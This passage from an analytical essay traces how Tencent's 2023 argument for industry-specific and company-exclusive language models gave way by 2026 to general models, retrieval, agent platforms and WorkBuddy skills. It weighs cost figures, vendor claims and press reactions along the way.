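| Calculations for fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Calculations for a year of answers | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Memory for the parameters, at two bytes each | 20 GB | 200 GB | 812 GB |

The smaller of the first two models needs a tenth of the computation, and most of the saving comes from running it. Over a year, it saves about 110 times the computation used to fine-tune it. A firm with 50 questions a day would save only about half of the fine-tuning computation in a year, so it would need nearly two years to break even on computation alone.

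Hunyuan 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters form groups, or experts, and only some experts process each token, as Si Xiao, head of Tencent's research institute, explains in *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* (2024). Hunyuan 2.0 has about 40 times as many parameters as the 10-billion model but needs only 3.2 times as many calculations per token. Tong's link between size and running cost is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023.

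The small model still has a cost advantage, because a computer running the large one normally has to keep all 406 billion parameters in memory in case it needs them. A cloud provider can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of customers, but a company that insists on private deployment has to buy it for itself. The small model's cost advantage is therefore largest for the companies most concerned about privacy.

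Small models can do useful work. Si reports that a Tencent medical model with six billion parameters drafts more than 500 check-up reports a day at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, at about five seconds each, and that the hospital accepts over 96% of them. This figure again comes from the vendor, with no general model for comparison. But *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which describes MedGemma, found that the most expensive model it tested had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma's four-billion-parameter version, so using the small model could save a lot on tasks it does well.

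Computation is only part of the cost, because someone also has to supply the training examples. If an expert needs three minutes to write and check each one, 10,000 examples take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, makes training cheaper by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. A refined version can fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single GPU. Cheaper training methods like these don't reduce the time needed to prepare the examples.

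To move to a better base model, the company has to pay for fine-tuning and testing again, because the added parameters fit only the model they were trained with. It can reuse its examples. Tencent Cloud said in January 2026 that Tencent had released more than 30 new Hunyuan models in a year, including ones for images and video. A customer doesn't need to follow every release, but if it never updates, its specialised model may become worse than the latest general one, as happened to BloombergGPT. With retrieval, the company can usually keep its documents and change the model, after testing the new combination.

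An exclusive model is most likely to save money when a company has a large, steady volume of similar questions, already has good examples, and can use a small model. A company with few questions, or whose work changes every few months, would probably do better renting a general model.

### The tenfold gain in risk control

Tencent's most striking figure for an industry model came in July 2023, when it claimed a tenfold efficiency gain in financial risk control, the work of spotting fraud and borrowers who are unlikely to repay. AASTOCKS describes the baseline only as "traditional risk control" and doesn't report what Tencent measured, on which data, or at which bank. The figure doesn't appear in Tong's published speech from the same conference.

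"Efficiency" could mean, for example, that Tencent built a new fraud detector in a tenth of the time, or that it checked ten times as many applications per employee. A bank couldn't tell from either whether it would lose less money to fraud, because a faster system can also approve bad loans faster.

The baseline matters more for Tong's argument. Traditional risk control usually means fixed rules and statistical scores, so a tenfold gain over it, if real, would be a reason to replace an old system. To show that a bank needs an industry model, Tencent would have had to give a general-purpose model the same records and compare how many frauds each model caught and how many honest customers each turned away.

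## How was the position received, and how has it changed?

### Reactions in 2023

Reporters who covered the June launch disagreed about whether Tencent was being careful or was just late. Lv thought that working with partners on industry models was "a more cautious approach" and "probably a more winnable" one, because Tencent's Chinese rivals had marketed their large models heavily without a commercial breakthrough. But Lv also thought Tencent needed much better technology and applications to win many customers beyond its existing ones.

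In the *South China Morning Post*, Jiang described Tencent as the latest big Chinese technology company to join the "ChatGPT-frenzy". But Wu Yongjian, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, told the press conference that the company had been developing AI for a decade and that ChatGPT hadn't fundamentally changed its strategy. Both descriptions could fit a company that was adding a new kind of model to applications it already sold.

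The Chinese news site Jiemian raised the question of price. Tong promised a suitable model at a reasonable cost, but Cui reported that Tong's colleague Wu Yunsheng acknowledged clients found such services expensive, though Wu said the price was justified. Cui added that internet text is fragmented and often poor, which raises the cost of training. That cost still applies to an industry model because somebody has to train the general model it is built on, so whether the customer saves money depends on how much of the cost the supplier passes on.

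Other Chinese executives made much the same case as Tong. A week after the launch, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, told a conference that public models fell short on industry knowledge, data security, trustworthy content and cost control. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) reports that he wanted "vertical" models for particular fields. Like Tong, Zhou had a commercial interest in the problem he described, because his company sells protection against security risks.

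Huawei went furthest with its Pangu 3.0 models, announced in July 2023, whose three layers closely resembled Tencent's sequence of general, industry and exclusive models. Li describes a bottom layer of five general models, with 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The second layer had models for industries such as finance and mining, and the third had models for single jobs, such as spotting foreign objects on a conveyor belt. Customers could also train exclusive models on their own data. Li remarked that Pangu couldn't write poems, unlike ChatGPT.

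Huawei also published more figures than Tong did. Its *Shaping the Future beyond Chatbots* (2023) claimed that the company's railway model could recognise more than 430 types of fault and filter out 95% of the images that showed none, leaving inspectors to study the rest. Huawei didn't say how many images of faults the model discarded by mistake, which a railway would most need to know. Another Pangu system forecast the weather from 43 years of data, and Huawei said it was more precise than conventional forecasting. These are good examples of specialised AI, but they work on photographs and weather records, so they offer little evidence about whether an insurer should train its own language model.

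Direct criticism of Tong is hard to find. The press questioned Tencent's timing, prices and number of new customers, and rivals offered similar products. No prominent Chinese founder or analyst seems to have argued in reply to him in 2023 that better general models would soon make industry models unnecessary. Tencent's chief AI scientist came closest to making that argument, three years later.

### Hunyuan opens to companies

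On 7 September 2023, Tencent opened its general model, Hunyuan, to companies, less than three months after Tong had told them that most didn't need one. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Business-Focused AI as Race With China Peers Heats Up* (2023) reported that Tencent was offering Hunyuan as a foundation for companies' own applications. *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* (Cao, 2023) reported that a chatbot for the public was still on hold. Tencent was already using Hunyuan to help its programmers write code and its customer-service staff answer questions.

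Tencent kept selling the industry models. It told companies they could build tools on Hunyuan as well as train their own models through the June service. It now counted 20 industries instead of ten, but still "more than 50 solutions", so the wider coverage was probably due in part to how it counted.

Tong said that Tencent had balanced the "exciting performance" of consumer chatbots with companies' need to work efficiently, cut costs and protect their data. He had set out the same aims in June, but customers now had a second way to pursue them. A travel company could add its booking rules directly to Hunyuan instead of using the tourism model.

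### Retrieval and agents, 2024–2025

Tencent's later products relied less on customers training models. In 2024 it released CodeBuddy, an assistant for programmers, and earned some revenue by installing it on customers' own computers. Tong recalled this in a 2026 essay for Tencent's internal magazine, summarised in 紫牛新闻's *腾讯汤道生谈AI长跑* (2026). Tencent was still selling private deployment, but the product was now designed for one kind of work in any industry.

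Tencent also renamed its "knowledge engine" the Agent Development Platform. An agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. KrASIA's *Tencent doubles down on agentic AI with latest Hunyuan updates* describes the platform as combining retrieval with tools for drawing on specialist knowledge and designing workflows.

A hotel could use such a platform to handle cancellations without training a model. The agent would identify the booking, look up the current terms, work out the refund and ask the guest to confirm.

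Wu Yunsheng, who had asked in 2023 for partners to teach Tencent about their industries, now stressed what large models could do on their own. Wu told KrASIA that older AI had often done poorly at tasks such as summarising, which require a deep understanding of language, and that large models had changed this.

In May 2025 Tong presented a strategy with four parts: language models, agents, knowledge bases and infrastructure. Industry models weren't one of them. He promised agents that "understand the business, can execute tasks, deliver results, and ensure strong security" (Zhang, 2025, *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases*). In 2023 he had expected the exclusive model to supply that understanding.

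Version 3.0 of the agent platform followed in September. Tencent (2025) said that it helped companies build "stable, secure, and business-aligned agents using proprietary data". A customer's data were as important as before, but retrieval and workflows could now supply them to a model that hadn't been trained on them. Tencent also claimed that LearnShare, its knowledge base for companies, answered with 92% accuracy and had more than 300,000 corporate users. Tencent described no test for the 92% figure or for the 80% that Tong gave for general models in 2023, so comparing them can't show an improvement.

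Analysts from the research firm Forrester attended the September summit and saw a wider shift in emphasis among Chinese cloud companies, from scores on standard tests to agents that work inside a customer's existing systems. They described the new phase as pragmatic and focused on cost, reliability and integration. They also reported that Tencent ran the world's largest installation of DeepSeek, a general-purpose model from another Chinese company. By then, Tencent was making money from other companies' general models as well as its own.

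Forrester thought that Tencent had more to do on governance, and suggested that the agent platform could offer customers version records, compliance monitoring and risk-management tools. These would help a company worried about the legal liabilities that Tong had raised in 2023 to establish which version of an agent gave a wrong answer and what the agent had read beforehand.

### Many models for different purposes

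At Davos in January 2026, Tong again argued that one model can't do everything. He said people tend to imagine AI as "one big super system", when "there are many different types of models that serve different purposes". TechIntelPro's *Tencent Cloud CEO at Davos* (2026) also quotes him as saying that customers want choices and that Tencent's strategy is to provide "model agnostic" tools, which work with any model.

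This sounds close to his 2023 position, but the specialisation was of a different kind. The main customer example was Bambu Lab, a 3D printer maker, which used a Tencent model that generates three-dimensional objects. The 2023 models were supposed to specialise in the knowledge of an industry, but this one specialises in a type of output, so a games studio or a furniture shop could use it too.

### The conversation with Yao Shunyu

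On 5 June 2026, Tong interviewed Yao Shunyu on stage in Beijing. Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, joined Tencent as chief AI scientist in December 2025 and leads the work on Hunyuan. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) contains a machine translation of the conversation.

Yao said that developers once built a separate model for each task, so a translation model could only translate. Modern training had given them a "universal hammer that can strike any nail". He added that even a specialized model needs varied training data. An agent built only to write code also has to converse, search, follow instructions and reason, so its developers need examples of all of these.

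If Yao is right, a model trained mostly on one industry's material may lack skills its work requires. A claims assistant, for instance, has to know the policy and follow a confused customer through several questions. But Yao was comparing modern models with earlier single-task systems. Tencent's industry models started from a general language model and would have kept many of its skills, so his argument applies only partly to them. Yao wasn't responding to Tong's 2023 speech, and Tong didn't mention Yao's argument.

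Yao did think that a company's own information was becoming more important. As models get better at handling complicated inputs, he said, the advantage goes to whoever has those inputs, such as a record of what a user is doing or a company's internal data. He called such information "context", meaning what a model receives along with a request.

Yao Shunyu also defended small models. 量子位's *姚顺雨现身！公开回应腾讯AI落后了吗？* (2026) summarises his view that a small model as good as a large one could be worth far more in China today than a slight improvement in large models' performance on long tasks. Tong had praised small models for similar cost reasons in 2023, although he expected them to come from industry-specific training.

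Tong told Yao that customers and colleagues were increasingly anxious about the cost of tokens. He had watched models try one approach after another, including some that could perhaps have been ruled out in advance. This complicates his old argument that smaller models are cheaper, because the cost of an answer depends on its length as well as on the model's size. For example, at two calculations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and finishes a task in 1,000 tokens needs 64 trillion calculations. A model with 10 billion parameters that takes 5,000 tokens needs 100 trillion, over 50% more.

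### Larger and smaller models

Tong told reporters the same day that models still improve as they gain parameters, according to Jiemian's *对话腾讯汤道生* (June 2026). He said developers were therefore making several sizes, with smaller models for work where cost matters most and larger, more expensive ones for especially hard problems.

He also attributed much of what agents could do to better models. He said a model from two or three years earlier certainly wouldn't achieve the same results in the same tool. That range includes the models of June 2023, when he was telling companies to use industry data to close the gap. His remark suggests that general progress has since closed part of it.

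He was referring to WorkBuddy, an agent for office work that Tencent had built on CodeBuddy earlier in the year. In automatic mode, WorkBuddy sends different questions to different models. Liu Yi, the Tencent Cloud vice-president in charge of it, said that much of its work didn't need a top model, according to 陈 (2026) in *当友商狂卷Token营收，腾讯AI为什么敢给智能体业务“不设KPI”？*. This keeps Tong's principle that the model should fit the job, but the software now chooses a model for each question, whereas in 2023 a company would have had to choose one before it started training.

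陈 also reports an example from Wu Yunsheng that shows how Tencent's advice had changed. Wu recommended WorkBuddy for writing up a meeting, but said a hotel that wanted an agent to serve all its guests would need the Agent Development Platform, because serving so many members of the public requires stable and reliable answers. Three years earlier, in 2023, Tong's main example of an industry model had been a robot that did very similar work, answering holiday-makers' questions.

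The rest of the Chinese industry was moving towards larger general models again. *WAIC现场，国产大模型集体“摸高”* (吕, 2026) reports that several people at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 said Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, had shown once more that larger models are more capable. A manager at the AI company iFlytek described using models with hundreds of billions of parameters for everyday work and models with trillions for complex reasoning, a division much like Tong's. Even the smaller models in this scheme may be larger than the original Hunyuan was.

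In his August essay, Tong returned to reliability. He distinguished personal agents, which carry out a user's wishes, from service agents, which act for an organisation and serve its staff or customers. 紫牛新闻 reports that an organisation must take responsibility for everything its service agent puts out and must prevent misuse. The information has to be accurate, current and secure. In Tong's account, a company could meet these demands with an agent platform that includes retrieval, testing and security controls.

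He gave the example of an employee who asks WorkBuddy for a report on a customer. WorkBuddy plans the work and writes a draft. When it needs customer records or pricing rules, it requests them from a service agent, which checks the employee's identity and permissions before returning anything.

### What Tong kept and what receded

By the time of Tencent's autumn summit on 29 October 2026, Tong was applying his 2023 argument about privacy and running costs to Tencent's own business. A reporter asked why the assistant in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, didn't use Hunyuan as its main model. Tong answered that WeChat handles extremely sensitive personal chats and serves more than a billion people, so it couldn't sustain a model with over a trillion parameters, though WorkBuddy can (Jiemian's October interview).

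He had also kept and extended the idea of giving customers a choice of models. WorkBuddy works with Hunyuan, open models such as Kimi, and models that companies run themselves. Tong said that many customers don't want to be tied to one model when the rankings may change every two weeks and prices differ from task to task, so Tencent would keep its multi-model strategy. He also said that companies no longer debated whether to invest in AI and mostly wanted to discuss how to create a safe environment for it.

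Training a company's exclusive model from an industry model was central to the 2023 argument, but Tong's reported statements from 2026 don't recommend it. In 2023, "scene data" was meant for training models, whereas in the August essay, data from the same kinds of settings gave models context, and a record of past interactions could become a reusable "skill".

By October, WorkBuddy had more than 200,000 skills, which are written instructions that an agent can follow for a particular task. Much of the specialisation that Tencent once offered through a catalogue of models was now in these instructions, which any sufficiently capable model could read. Tong said that WorkBuddy's enterprise edition was in use in over 50 industries and at half of China's 500 largest companies, but he didn't say how many of their employees used it.

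This makes it easier for a customer to leave. When asked whether companies could take their skills with them, Tong said they could, because skills are just text. Fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new model so easily. But a customer that left would still have to reconnect its skills to its databases and software elsewhere, and Tong admitted that he naturally wanted the product to be hard to give up.

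Tong had also changed his measure of success and no longer spoke of the share of problems that a model could solve. In the October interview, according to Caijing, he said that attention had moved from parameters and test scores to what people get from AI, and he offered token consumption as a rough sign of what users will pay for. His keynote had cited official figures that put China's daily use at over 500 trillion tokens in July, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：AI智能体重塑企业生产力* (2026). But as Tong had pointed out to Yao, an agent that tries three dead ends also consumes tokens. A company would learn more from his other proposed test, whether savings and new revenue cover the bill.

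The move away from exclusive models was only partial. Tencent Cloud's platform still offered fine-tuning in January 2026, and a company that has trained its own model can connect it to WorkBuddy. Tong doesn't appear to have announced a change of mind or withdrawn what he said in 2023.

Tong has partly explained the change by saying that models improved, customers wanted to switch between them, and new ones arrived constantly. Frequent releases also make an exclusive model less attractive, though this is an inference, not something Tong said. Luck also mattered. He told reporters in June that Tencent hadn't planned WorkBuddy's popularity two or three years earlier, and he wrote in his August essay that the company had nearly cut back the team behind it.

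A chip shortage may also have contributed. Tong said in June that for two or three years Tencent had put its own products ahead of renting GPUs to customers. Customers need GPUs to train exclusive models, so the shortage probably made those models harder to sell, although Tong didn't make that connection.

In November 2026 Tencent released Hy4, a version of Hunyuan with 770 billion parameters, and Hy4 flash, with 224 billion. *姚顺雨团队回应近百个问题* (郑, 2026) reports that Yao's team told users Hy4 sometimes reasons for too long, and that the team had trained the flash version to be briefer. The team plans a much larger model next and is also considering one with 24 to 31 billion parameters. All four are general-purpose models, so if Tencent releases the smallest, companies will be able to get a compact model from Tencent without any industry training.
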